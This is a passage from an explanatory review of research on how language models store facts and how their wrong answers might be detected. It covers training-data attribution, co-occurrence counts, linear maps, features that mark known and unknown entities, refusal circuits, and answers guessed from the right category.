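The study also provides a small test of error detection, because each model had answered half of its factual questions wrongly. Ruis and colleagues measured how steeply influence fell from the top-ranked document to the 500th. For the 7B model, the average exponent of this decline was −0.34 for both right and wrong answers. For the 35B model, it was −0.32 for right answers and −0.34 for wrong ones, a difference smaller than the variation between questions. The concentration of influence was therefore almost no help in telling right answers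 from wrong ones. Other properties of the ranking might be more useful, but a false answer can also have influential documents, since something in training made it likely.

Tracing answers to the training data takes too much computation for routine use, because ranking all the data for one answer would take about as much as training the model. Ruis and colleagues made their study feasible by using a sample of the data and processing all the questions in a single pass. Comparing documents by their words takes less computation but is much less accurate. *STRIDE* (2026) reports a test of one such method, TF-IDF, against models trained on 256 different subsets of the data. TF-IDF took more than eight hours, and the correlation between its predictions and the models' behaviour was below 0.1.

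### Disputes over influence functions

Some researchers doubt that influence functions work on large language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports consistently poor results on three tasks and suggests approximation error as one reason. Methods that used curvature did about as well as methods that ignored it, which counts against influence functions because their formula uses curvature through H⁻¹.

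One reply is that critics test influence functions against the wrong target. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) explains that Bae and colleagues showed the calculations can track the effect of a little further training, which is meaningful even when it differs from the effect of retraining without a document. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) add that training is random, so two runs on the same data produce different models. They ask how a document changes the range of likely outcomes, and from this they derive influence functions without assuming the loss has a simple bowl shape.

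These replies clarify what the formula means, but they don't show that it finds the documents someone checking an answer would want. Experiments that remove data provide more direct evidence. When Ruis and colleagues removed influential documents from the data used to fine-tune a 7B model, accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports training 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed, to validate its use of influence functions for grammar. It cautions that the scores don't predict the size of the effect of removing sentences, and may miss redundant sentences that matter only as a group.

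For facts, the results are less encouraging. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia and identified facts it had learned, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, and those that mentioned only one half if that half was a fairly uncommon name. A second model, trained on the remaining text, did not know 261 of the facts. For these facts, sentences that mention both halves should be highly influential on the first model, but they made up at most 26% of the ten top-ranked sentences, or 35% in a similar test with another text collection. With K-FAC, about two-thirds of the top sentences in the Wikipedia test mentioned only one half.

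Some of those sentences may have mattered. Training on text that often mentions "Warsaw" makes a model more likely to give it as an answer, whatever the question. The first model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia covered reasonably well, so around 400 of them survived the removal. The filter probably missed some sentences with unusual forms of a name. The model could also have worked out some answers from related facts or, because the test was multiple choice, from how common each option was. Facts like these don't come from one small set of documents.

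Influence functions did better on grammar. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten training examples contained the same construction. Results also depend on the task. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a benchmark on which no single method of tracing training data was best at every task.

### Counting phrases in the training text

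Counting is much simpler than computing influence. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, matched phrases from test questions with phrases of similar meaning from the correct answers, and counted how often both appeared in the same training document. From these counts they estimated how strongly the training text links the two:

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = count of both together / count of the question phrase

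If a question phrase occurs 2,000 times and the answer phrase accompanies it 500 times, the estimate is 0.25. Wang and colleagues define *distributional memorisation* as the rank correlation between these estimates and the probabilities the model gives to the answer phrases. A value of 1 means that the two rankings of the pairs are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

In the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, the effect was strongest for factual questions. On TriviaQA, the correlation exceeded 0.35 and rose with model size. On questions that mainly require knowledge in MMLU, an academic test, it exceeded 0.25 but fell with model size. Translation and the GSM8K word problems showed no significant correlation.

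Wang and colleagues conclude that models answer factual questions mostly by memorising and harder ones mostly by generalising. The evidence that models memorise facts is good, but the evidence for generalisation is weaker, because they define it as the opposite of this correlation. A model that guessed at random would therefore appear to generalise. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so the lack of correlation there could reflect failure. Translation is more convincing evidence of generalisation, because larger models translated better while producing more phrase pairs that never appear together in the training data.

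For each test question, Wang and colleagues used gradients to estimate the influence of 50 documents with both phrases and 50 with only the answer phrase. Documents with both had more influence on average, which supports the link between facts and counts. This is compatible with Sindlinger and colleagues' results. Sentences that mention only one name are far more common, so they can fill the top ten even if a typical one has less influence.

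### Using counts to check an answer

Counts measure coverage directly, and indexes of the training text make them fast enough to use on single answers. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested how well counts also predict errors. They used the RedPajama models, whose 1.3 trillion tokens of training text are public, and counted how often short sequences of tokens from each question and answer appeared in that text.

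For questions without a source text, the counts for the question gave an AUROC of about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing. The model's own log-probability was a better detector, and adding the counts to it helped a little. On TriviaQA, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, adding them raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%. The gain was larger on NQ-Open, another set of questions, but results there varied widely between runs. Very common answers were often wrong, possibly because the model had defaulted to stock phrases, so high coverage of the words in an answer doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

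Counting names gives a more specific warning than counting arbitrary sequences. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks up sources when a model seems likely to be wrong. Before the model answers, the system checks whether the names in the question are rare in the training data. After each sentence, it extracts the claims and checks whether the two names in each claim ever appear within about 1,000 tokens of each other in that data. If they never do, the system searches Wikipedia and has the model rewrite the sentence. Each count takes milliseconds, even in a collection of 4 trillion tokens.

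In one example, a model gave the wrong director for a film with high confidence, so a detector based on the model's own uncertainty missed the error. Counting how often the film and that director appeared together in the training data exposed the mistake, because they never did. On 1,000 questions that required combining several facts, the system raised the accuracy of OLMo-2 7B from 20.1% without any lookup to 32.7%. The best rival method, which used the model's internal uncertainty to decide when to search, reached 25.3%. These results show that the whole system works, but they combine the benefits of detecting errors and finding good sources, and they don't show what share of flagged claims were wrong.

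Min and colleagues point out that if two names never appear together in the training data, there is reason to doubt an answer that links them, but appearing together doesn't confirm the answer, because the names may be connected in some other way. A film's title, for example, will often appear near the names of people who didn't direct it. The check also makes sense only for answers that require a stored fact, so it would wrongly flag a correct answer to the long sum.

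The method needs access to the training text or something similar. When Min and colleagues used OLMo-2's training data as a stand-in for Qwen2.5-32B's, accuracy on the same questions was still 14.1 percentage points higher than with the best rival method. Large collections of web text overlap enough for this to work with common subjects, but a model trained on private documents may have learned facts that are missing from the public collection.

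### Inferring frequency from activations

We may be able to estimate coverage without any training text. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched the activations of OLMo and GPT-J, open models with public training data, for signs of how often something appeared in that data.

They studied factual relations such as the one between a singer and a band. When a model completes "John Lennon is the lead singer of", it turns its activations for the name, s, into final activations, o, from which it predicts "The Beatles". This passes through many layers, but for some relations a single linear map is a close approximation:

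o ≈ Ws + b

The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every singer. Merullo and colleagues estimated them from eight examples of each relation and measured the quality of each map in two ways. *Faithfulness* is how often the map predicts the same token as the full model. *Causality* is how often using the map to edit the activations for one name makes the model give the answer for another, such as a different singer's band.

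The maps tended to be better for facts that appeared more often in the training data. In OLMo 7B, the correlation between a relation's causality and how often its pairs of names appeared together was 0.82. Causality was above 0.9 for relations whose pairs appeared together at least 1,000 times on average. The same threshold was about 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo 1B. This held at any stage of training, so the number of appearances seemed to matter more than when they occurred.

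A good map suggests breadth, because one matrix serves every name in the relation. But the map's quality depends heavily on coverage in the training data, and a relation can lack a good map even when the model answers correctly. OLMo 7B matched stars to their constellations with 84% accuracy when given a few examples, but the map's causality score was only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average. If rare facts lack a shared map, the model may store them more individually, which would fit the heavy damage Goodfire's edit did to rare relations.

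Merullo and colleagues then reversed the analysis and used a regression model to predict frequency from the quality of the maps. They trained it on one language model and tested it on new relations in the other. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true frequency. The table compares this regression with one that used only the language model's log-probabilities and accuracy, and with always guessing the average frequency.

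| Frequency to predict | Tested on | With linear maps | Without linear maps | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone ("The Beatles") | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Answer alone | OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Both names together | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Both names together | OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The maps clearly helped predict how often an answer appeared in GPT-J's training data. They were less useful for predicting how often a pair of names appeared together, which is a closer measure of how often the fact itself appeared. Most pairs had similar frequencies, so guessing the average was already right more than half the time. Merullo and colleagues describe their results for pairs as barely better than that.

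Individual predictions could be far off. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data. The regression estimated 5,826 for a question about Prince William's mother and 131 for one about Prince Harry's, though the answer is the same. For the constellation Boötes, it overestimated the frequency by a factor of 346.

Once a map exists, measuring it for a new question should take much less computation than ranking millions of documents. But someone has to identify the relation first and supply examples of it. The regression also used the probability of the correct answer. A person checking for errors wouldn't know the correct answer, so they would have to use the probability of the model's own answer instead.

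The experiments predicted frequency, not whether particular answers were right. Causality was usually close to accuracy across whole relations, with an average gap of 11 percentage points in the fully trained OLMo models. Single answers are harder to judge because maps built from examples the model had answered wrongly worked as well as maps built from correct ones. This suggests that the model can apply the right relation and still give the wrong name.

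## How models tell known names from unknown ones

A model's activations indicate coverage more directly than the quality of linear maps does. When the model reads a name, some of its features respond according to whether it can recall facts about that person or thing. If the provincial surveyor's name activates a feature for unfamiliar names, a system could warn the user before the model writes a date.

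### Features for known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for these features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two open models from Google. The researchers took about 35,000 names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata, and had the models complete statements about their attributes, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. A name counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded names with only one right answer. They acknowledge that this rule is rough, because a model can guess a song's genre without knowing the song.

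They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the activations at the last token of each name, and counted how often each feature fired (had a value above zero). A feature's separation score is the difference between two firing rates:

separation score for unknown names = (share of unknown names on which it fires) − (share of known names on which it fires)

Suppose a feature fires on 540 of 900 unknown players and 30 of 600 known ones. Its score is the difference between those rates, 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. Using only whether the feature fires to pick out unknown players would give an AUROC of about 0.78. For features that detect known names, the score is the rate on known names minus the rate on unknown ones.

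In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The middle layers contained the most general features. Ferrando and colleagues ranked features for generality by their lowest score across the four types of name, so a feature with scores of 0.55, 0.70, 0.62 and 0.48 would rank above one that scored 0.90 for players but 0.10 for songs. They excluded features that fired on more than 2% of random tokens.

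The selected features are sensitive to small changes in a name. In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", while the "unknown" feature fires on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features also work on types of name that weren't used to select them, such as companies and imaginary kingdoms. So the feature that indicates whether the model has memories of a name is broad, even though the memory of any one song is narrow.

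As a check, the researchers tested the models on 283 songs released after their training data ended. The models included Llama 3.1 8B, in which the researchers had found similar features.

| Share of the new songs | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Known" feature fires | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| "Unknown" feature fires | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction for all three models, but the "unknown" feature missed nearly half of the new songs in both Gemma models. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data in another context. Llama's higher rate doesn't necessarily mean its feature is more accurate, because that feature also fires more often on ordinary text (2.6% of tokens, compared with 0.5% for Gemma 2 2B).

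Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation on general web text between a feature's activation and the probability of the token it fired on. The highest correlation in any of the models was 0.067. This is evidence against the possibility that the features simply detect unlikely sequences of tokens, which obscure names often contain because their spelling is hard to predict.

### From recognition to refusal

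Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base models. The chat versions were trained further, partly to decline questions they can't answer. To test whether the chat models use the same features when they refuse, the researchers steered the models with those features as they responded to 100 questions about unknown names.

Adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question, whatever the type of name. Removing that direction from the model's weights, so that no layer could write to it, greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced them only slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the "known" direction didn't reduce refusals. Still, the results suggest that models learn to recognize names while learning to predict text, and that chat training then connects this recognition to refusal.

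Steering also affects recall. The attention heads that fetch facts about a name attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention, even for famous names. In Gemma 2 9B, however, the top "unknown" feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, while the second-ranked feature did so in nine.

These experiments made large changes to the model's activations. In the refusal tests, the added direction was about twice as long as the model's whole activation vector, and its effect depended on the exact strength. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B normally answered Berlin when asked for the birthplace of the player Leo Barnhorst. With the direction added at a strength of 200, it replied that it had no access to such information, but at 500, within the range used in the main tests, it described him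 as a professional soccer player. At 700, it asked for the correct spelling of his name.

### Refusal as the default

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, as they had for addition, to trace how an ordinary question leads Claude 3.5 Haiku to refuse when nobody is steering it. They began with an invented person, Michael Batkin. Claude chose pickleball when it only had to continue a sentence about the sport he plays. When a user asked about his sport in a chat, it apologised and said that it couldn't find a sports figure of that name.

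The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate this group, so Claude declines by default. A second group, for unfamiliar names, adds to the effect and also seems to activate whenever a name appears. Features for sports were pushing Claude to name a sport, but the push to decline was stronger.

Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him, which activate more general features for known people and known answers. These general features suppress the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features, which lets Claude answer "basketball". This arrangement is efficient because a model can learn to recognise the names its training data covers well, but it can't learn in advance what every unfamiliar name will look like.

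Interventions mostly confirmed this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make it decline to answer about Jordan. The researchers also needed quite strong interventions, compared with the features' normal activity, to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

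Their work supports the findings in Gemma and adds an explanation for some hallucinations. If a model declines to answer by default, it makes something up when recognition of a name wrongly turns that default off.

### A familiar name and a missing fact

Lindsey and colleagues found such a case when they asked Claude to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on their own team, Claude said it couldn't confidently name one.

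Karpathy's name activated several features for known people and known answers, and these partly suppressed the "can't answer" features. No "known answer" features were active for Batson. When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known answer" features for Karpathy, Claude eventually declined that question too. Claude evidently knew enough about Karpathy to recognise him and pick a title from the right field, but it didn't reliably recall which papers were his. The features were less active for Karpathy than for Jordan, which might be a sign that an answer is unreliable, though two names are too few to establish that.

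The recognition signal thus indicates that a name is familiar, not that the model has stored the fact in question. The rule for labelling names in the Gemma study has the same limit. A film counts as known if the model gets its director and release date right, even if it gets the screenwriter, genre, running time and cast wrong. Likewise, a model may have stored where a surveyor worked and what he mapped but not his birthday, which it can't infer from the rest.

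A better error detector would respond to the whole question. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in chat models, using activations from just before the answer begins and excluding questions the model declined. They compared each feature's average activity before right and wrong answers, then chose the feature with the most consistent difference across types of name. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, which predates Gemma 2, the best feature predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it fires on statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation. The test excluded basketball players because the model declined nearly all questions about them. It also mixed familiar and unfamiliar names, so part of the score may still come from recognising names.

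Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separately tested the harder errors, which a model makes by using what it has learned about a person, in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. For example, a model may give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago instead of Honolulu because he has strong links with Chicago. By contrast, a model that has learned nothing about a person can only produce a typical city.

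To distinguish these errors, Cheang and colleagues asked LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 factual questions, then stopped its attention heads from carrying information from the name to the rest of the prompt. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as *associated* with the name. They found 1,406 associated errors, 7,381 other errors and 3,506 correct answers, then trained probes to separate each type of error from correct answers.

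| Signal | AUROC for associated errors | AUROC for other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

The model's own confidence was useless for detecting associated errors, and the probes were only modestly better. The attention result partly follows from how the researchers defined the two groups, but the other probes also did much worse on associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true.

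Associated errors are also more common for famous names. They made up about 29% of all errors about the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, compared with about 1% for the least popular. A detector based on recognition would therefore miss more of the errors about well-known people, which users may be least inclined to check.

Training a model to refuse doesn't remove the difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors. It then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 28% of those with associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. So for familiar subjects, the model was no more likely to refuse when its original answer was wrong than when it was right. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for such questions to only 33%.

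But a wrong answer doesn't always mean the fact is missing. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found many failures in which they could decode the start of the correct answer from a model's middle layers, but a different token scored highest at the end. Strengthening the correct token often made the model choose it, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

### Detecting ignorance and answering anyway

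A model may still answer a question about a name even when its activations correctly mark the name as unfamiliar. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested models on the names of 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. Probes read each model's activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. In the largest model from each of four families, the probes separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier given only the spelling reached 0.79, so spelling explains some of the probes' success, but probably not all of it.

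Three of these models, Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B, never declined to answer. Each gave 1,600 answers, including 400 about people and places that don't exist. Brzezinka points out that a model can register that something exists without having any usable facts about it. For example, Qwen3-14B's probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.86, but the model gave mostly correct answers about only 7 of the 240 real names in the test.

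The fourth model, Gemma-4-12B, did decline some questions, so Brzezinka could repeat the steering experiment in a newer model. Shifting the activations towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for 42 well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Shifting them towards "familiar" lowered refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model made up fluent biographies instead. Shifts of the same size in random directions never produced a refusal and often produced nonsense. The effect was stronger and more symmetrical than in Gemma 2, although Brzezinka estimated the direction from the same athletes used in the test.

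Gemma-4's refusals depended on more than whether it recognised a name. It declined to answer between 52% and 64% of the time for real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of the time for real cities. The model seems to have learned to be cautious about biographies in general, even for some people it recognises. The refusal rate alone is therefore a poor guide to what a model has stored.

Recognition and refusal also appear to be separate in models that were never trained to refuse. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model entirely on Classical Chinese. Its perplexity averaged 31.3 on 92 real historical events and 74.7 on 92 invented ones, so it had learned something about which events took place. But only 3.5% of its responses to unfamiliar questions included expressions of doubt, compared with 8.3%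 for familiar ones.

Chen and colleagues trace this reversal to the training data, where officials often say they are too foolish to know before giving a detailed answer. The model had apparently learned to express doubt as a matter of style. They treat the reversal as only suggestive because the comparison comes from successive stages of a single training run. They also tested seven other models, in English and Japanese. Six of the eight models, including their own, had higher perplexity on invented history, but none expressed doubt in a way that matched the gaps in its knowledge.

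Models that have learned to decline can still fail to do so. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of their questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. They measured each model's inclination just before it wrote its first token:

margin = (highest score of any token that begins an answer) − (highest score of any token that begins an admission of ignorance)

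A positive margin means the model favours answering over admitting ignorance. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25. Probabilities grow exponentially with these scores, so the best opening for an answer was about 26 times as probable as the best opening for an admission of ignorance.

The models' margins tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, and separated them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, which was too high for the models to decline them. This share ranged from 11% in one model to 41% in another.

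To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues identified the attention heads and MLP layers that most affected the margin, typically about 5% of the total. Those that favour answering generally come earlier in the model than those that favour declining. Even when a model declined, the push towards answering grew through about the first 80% of its layers before the push to decline took over. When a model answered an unanswerable question, the push to decline came later and was too weak to prevent the answer.

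The researchers strengthened the correction by amplifying, up to threefold, the components that favour declining. The models then attempted about a third fewer unanswerable questions, but they also declined 41.5% of the answerable ones, up from 32%. A small classifier that used the important components individually did better. Its decisions about whether to answer were correct 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin alone, and it declined only 12.7% of the answerable questions. The same approach improved decisions in models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The study didn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the one about Karpathy's papers.

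The closest evidence for still larger models comes from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, several of whom were also behind the Gemma work, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and references while a model writes a long answer. Claude 4 Sonnet produced the training labels by searching the web for each item. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them.

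On Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, or 0.90 when training also adjusted a small set of extra weights in the model. A version of *semantic entropy*, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 0.71. These probes examine names in the model's output, whereas the Gemma features respond to names in the input. A probe can also combine any information that helps predict the labels, so Llama-3.3-70B may not have the same recognition features as the smaller models.

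## Answers guessed from the right category

A wrong answer often belongs to the right category. A model that hasn't learned someone's birthday still gives a date, and Claude wrongly credited Karpathy with a paper from his field. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) put an irrelevant sentence before a factual question to study how models arrive at such answers. Llama-3 completed "The original language of A Secret was" with "French", but changed its answer to "Japanese" when the prompt began with a statement that Honda produces the Honda Civic.

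Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model combined the category of the requested answer, a language, with a feature of something in the prompt. Honda has many features, such as its products and its home country, but only the country leads naturally to a language, so combining "language" with "Japan" gives "Japanese".

### What an irrelevant sentence changes

The questions came from ParaRel, a collection of facts covering 39 types of relation, such as a person's mother tongue or a company's headquarters. The researchers turned these facts into about 27,600 incomplete statements. They gave the models each statement alone, then after each of roughly 3,900 unrelated facts, which made about 106 million prompts per model. These pairings are unlikely to have appeared in the training data, so a model that answers "Japanese" is probably not just reciting.

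| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after the sentence | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 47.2% | 43.1% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 35.3% | 48.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 30.9% | 28.0% | 57.1% |

Accuracy fell only slightly because many of the changes cancelled out or didn't affect it. For Llama-3, 11.5% of all answers changed from right to wrong and 7.4% from wrong to right. Another 19.4% changed from one wrong answer to another.

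Cheng and colleagues looked for answers that the sentence had prompted, which they identified as candidates in a model's top three that hadn't been in its top ten without the sentence. They checked 500 of these by hand and found that 84.4% belonged to the right category, 81.6% reflected a recognisable feature of the sentence, and 71.0% did both. One candidate in the wrong category was "Korea", which one of the models proposed after a sentence about the guitarist Lee Jong-hyun, although the question asked for a continent.

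The 71.0% adds little to the other two figures, because about 69% of the candidates would have had both properties even if they were unrelated. The standard for a feature was also generous. After the sentence about the guitarist, "Europe" would have counted because the guitar originated in Spain. A statistical test gives firmer evidence that the sentence influenced the answer. The researchers put each of 100 sentences before 100 questions from the same category and found that particular answers were strongly associated with particular sentences. The pairs they tested included Honda with "Japanese" for languages and Honda with "Japan" for places.

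The pattern is broad because it applies to many combinations of sentence and question. When asked for the original language of *A Hunting Accident*, a model answered "Italian" after a sentence about the opera composer Amilcare Ponchielli, "Japanese" after one about a Toyota, and "English" with no sentence at all. The pattern is probably useful in ordinary text, where neighbouring sentences are often about related things. But the original language of a particular work is a separate fact, like a birthday. For *A Secret*, the pattern displaced a better answer that the model had available.

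Some of the changes have a simpler cause. If the irrelevant sentence contains a word from the right category, such as "French" in a statement about someone's mother tongue, the model often copies that word.

The effect was about as common in Llama-3 70B and Pythia 12B, and when the questions were worded differently. The prompts were artificial, and all the models were base models, not chat assistants. The researchers also allowed only answers that began with a capital letter, which pushed the models towards names. So the rates don't show how often a chat assistant makes this kind of mistake in normal use.

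### The category comes before the answer

Cheng and colleagues used the *logit lens* to see how an answer develops inside a model. This method applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer, which gives the token the model would favour if it stopped there. In one example, Llama-3 8B had to name the original language of *Tow Truck Pluck* after a sentence about Honda. The top token was usually "languages" from layer 16 to layer 23 of 32. "English" then ranked first until "Japanese" overtook it in the final layer.

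On average over 2,000 prompts, words for the category also scored highest in the lower layers, and the scores of specific answers began to rise around the middle layers. This comparison somewhat favours the category, because the researchers used the highest score from a list of category words (seven for languages and 21 for places). The *Tow Truck Pluck* example doesn't have this problem, because "languages" outscored every other token in the vocabulary there.

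Readings from early layers also need care because the top tokens there may have little to do with the question. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that these tokens are mostly very common ones, which the paper interprets as guesses made before the model has gathered much context. But it found a similar progression in multiple-choice tasks, where models identify the suitable options in the first half of their layers and settle on one in the second half.

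Earlier work on correct answers suggests how a model can favor the right category without recalling the specific fact. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8B completes statements such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads, which they call relation heads, respond to "in the country of" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. Subject heads respond to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things associated with it, including ones irrelevant to the question. For example, a subject head raises the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the question is about his country. The model adds these contributions to those of the MLP layers and of heads that do both jobs.

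Suppose the relation heads add 3 points each to Italy, Spain and France, while the subject heads add 3 points each to Italy and Rome. Italy scores highest, with 6 points, although neither group of heads could have produced that result alone. For a building that wasn't in the model's training data, the subject heads may add nothing useful. The three countries then tie at 3 points, and a weak association from elsewhere in the prompt could decide the answer. Relation heads also add more to some answers than to others, whatever the subject, which might explain defaults such as "English". Chughtai and colleagues included only prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten, so applying their account to wrong answers is an extrapolation.

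### Two pathways compete

Cheng and colleagues next examined how the model chooses between an answer based on the question, such as "French", and one based on the irrelevant sentence, such as "Japanese". They selected 1,000 prompts for which the answer based on the irrelevant sentence ranked higher and 1,000 for which the answer based on the question ranked higher. Both kinds of answer were among the model's top three for every prompt.

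They added random noise to the model's representation of the key words in either the sentence or the question, then restored the original activations one at a time. If restoring an activation made "Japanese" more likely again, that activation belonged to the pathway from the sentence. In Llama-3 8B, the model started to combine information from the question around layer 8, while information from the sentence reached the final position from layer 17 onwards. Both pathways were active whichever answer the model gave, and their relative strength determined the answer.

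The researchers tested this more directly with an *attention knockout*. In layers 17 and 24, they stopped the final position from attending to the irrelevant sentence, so that it could use only the question. For prompts where the model had given the question-driven answer, they blocked attention to the question instead.

| | Sentence blocked | Question blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the context-driven answer | 25.5% → 13.1% | 6.6% → 11.3% |
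| Probability of the question-driven answer | 8.6% → 14.8% | 35.2% → 26.8% |
| Prompts on which the other kind of answer took over | 465 of 1,000 | 225 of 1,000 |

Blocking the sentence in layers 17 and 24 reduced the probability of the context-driven answer by 12.4 percentage points, compared with only 4.5 in two randomly chosen layers. This supports the claim that layers 17 and 24 are important for using the sentence. The evidence from blocking the question is weaker, because blocking it in two lower layers reduced the probability of the question-driven answer by 9.5 points, slightly more than the 8.4 points in layers 17 and 24.

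Even in the more successful test, 407 of the 1,000 prompts produced a context-driven answer. Information from the sentence can reach the final position through other layers, or indirectly through the words of the question. When the model does switch to the question-driven answer, that answer may still be wrong, because the model may not have learned the fact.

### Right answers by the wrong route

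Combining a category with an unrelated feature sometimes produces the right answer by luck. Cheng and colleagues give an example in which Llama-3 correctly answered "Portuguese" this way. Some of the 7.4% of answers that went from wrong to right probably have the same explanation. Others may reflect real knowledge, since even an irrelevant fact placed before the prompt indicates what sort of completion to give. Without one, a model completed "Alpha Island is a part of the continent of" with "Alpha".

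The same thing can happen without an irrelevant sentence. A model that says Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden may know this, or it may have guessed from her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use this example to criticise research that treats every correct answer as recall. They examined 1,209 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, all taken from earlier research on how models recall facts. They judged that the model had probably relied on a shortcut for 510. For 365, the subject was so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact.

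Saynova and colleagues then built separate sets of examples for exact recall, shortcuts, guesses and ordinary text that doesn't state a fact. They used the same technique of adding noise and restoring activations. For exact recall, the middle MLP layers at the last token of the name had the largest effect. For guesses, late layers at the end of the prompt mattered more, while no single position was decisive for shortcuts. When they mixed the first three sets in equal parts, the average looked like exact recall, even though only a third of the examples were exact recall.

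A small classifier that used these measurements identified which of the four sets an example came from with 72–78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. So the way the model reaches an answer leaves traces inside it. But the shortcut examples used invented people and the exact-recall examples used real ones, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise invented names. It also predicts how the model reached an answer, not whether the answer is right, so it would ideally flag "Sweden" as a guess even though that answer is correct.

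### A category without a fact as a warning

If a model has narrowed its answer to "a language" but has stored nothing that favours one language over another, a system could warn the user that the answer is a guess. Nobody seems to have tested this combination directly as an error detector, and Cheng and colleagues aimed to explain errors rather than detect them. Their results also suggest that the category alone would be useless as a warning, because the category formed about as strongly with the irrelevant sentence as without it, so a detector would also have to check whether the specific fact is missing.

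*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) gives a small example of what a missing fact might look like. The method subtracts a model's activations for one prompt from those for a closely matched prompt, then uses the logit lens to find words associated with the difference. In the small model Phi-2, Nikola Tesla's name produced words such as "alternating" and "electric", while a made-up inventor's name produced only fragments of that name.

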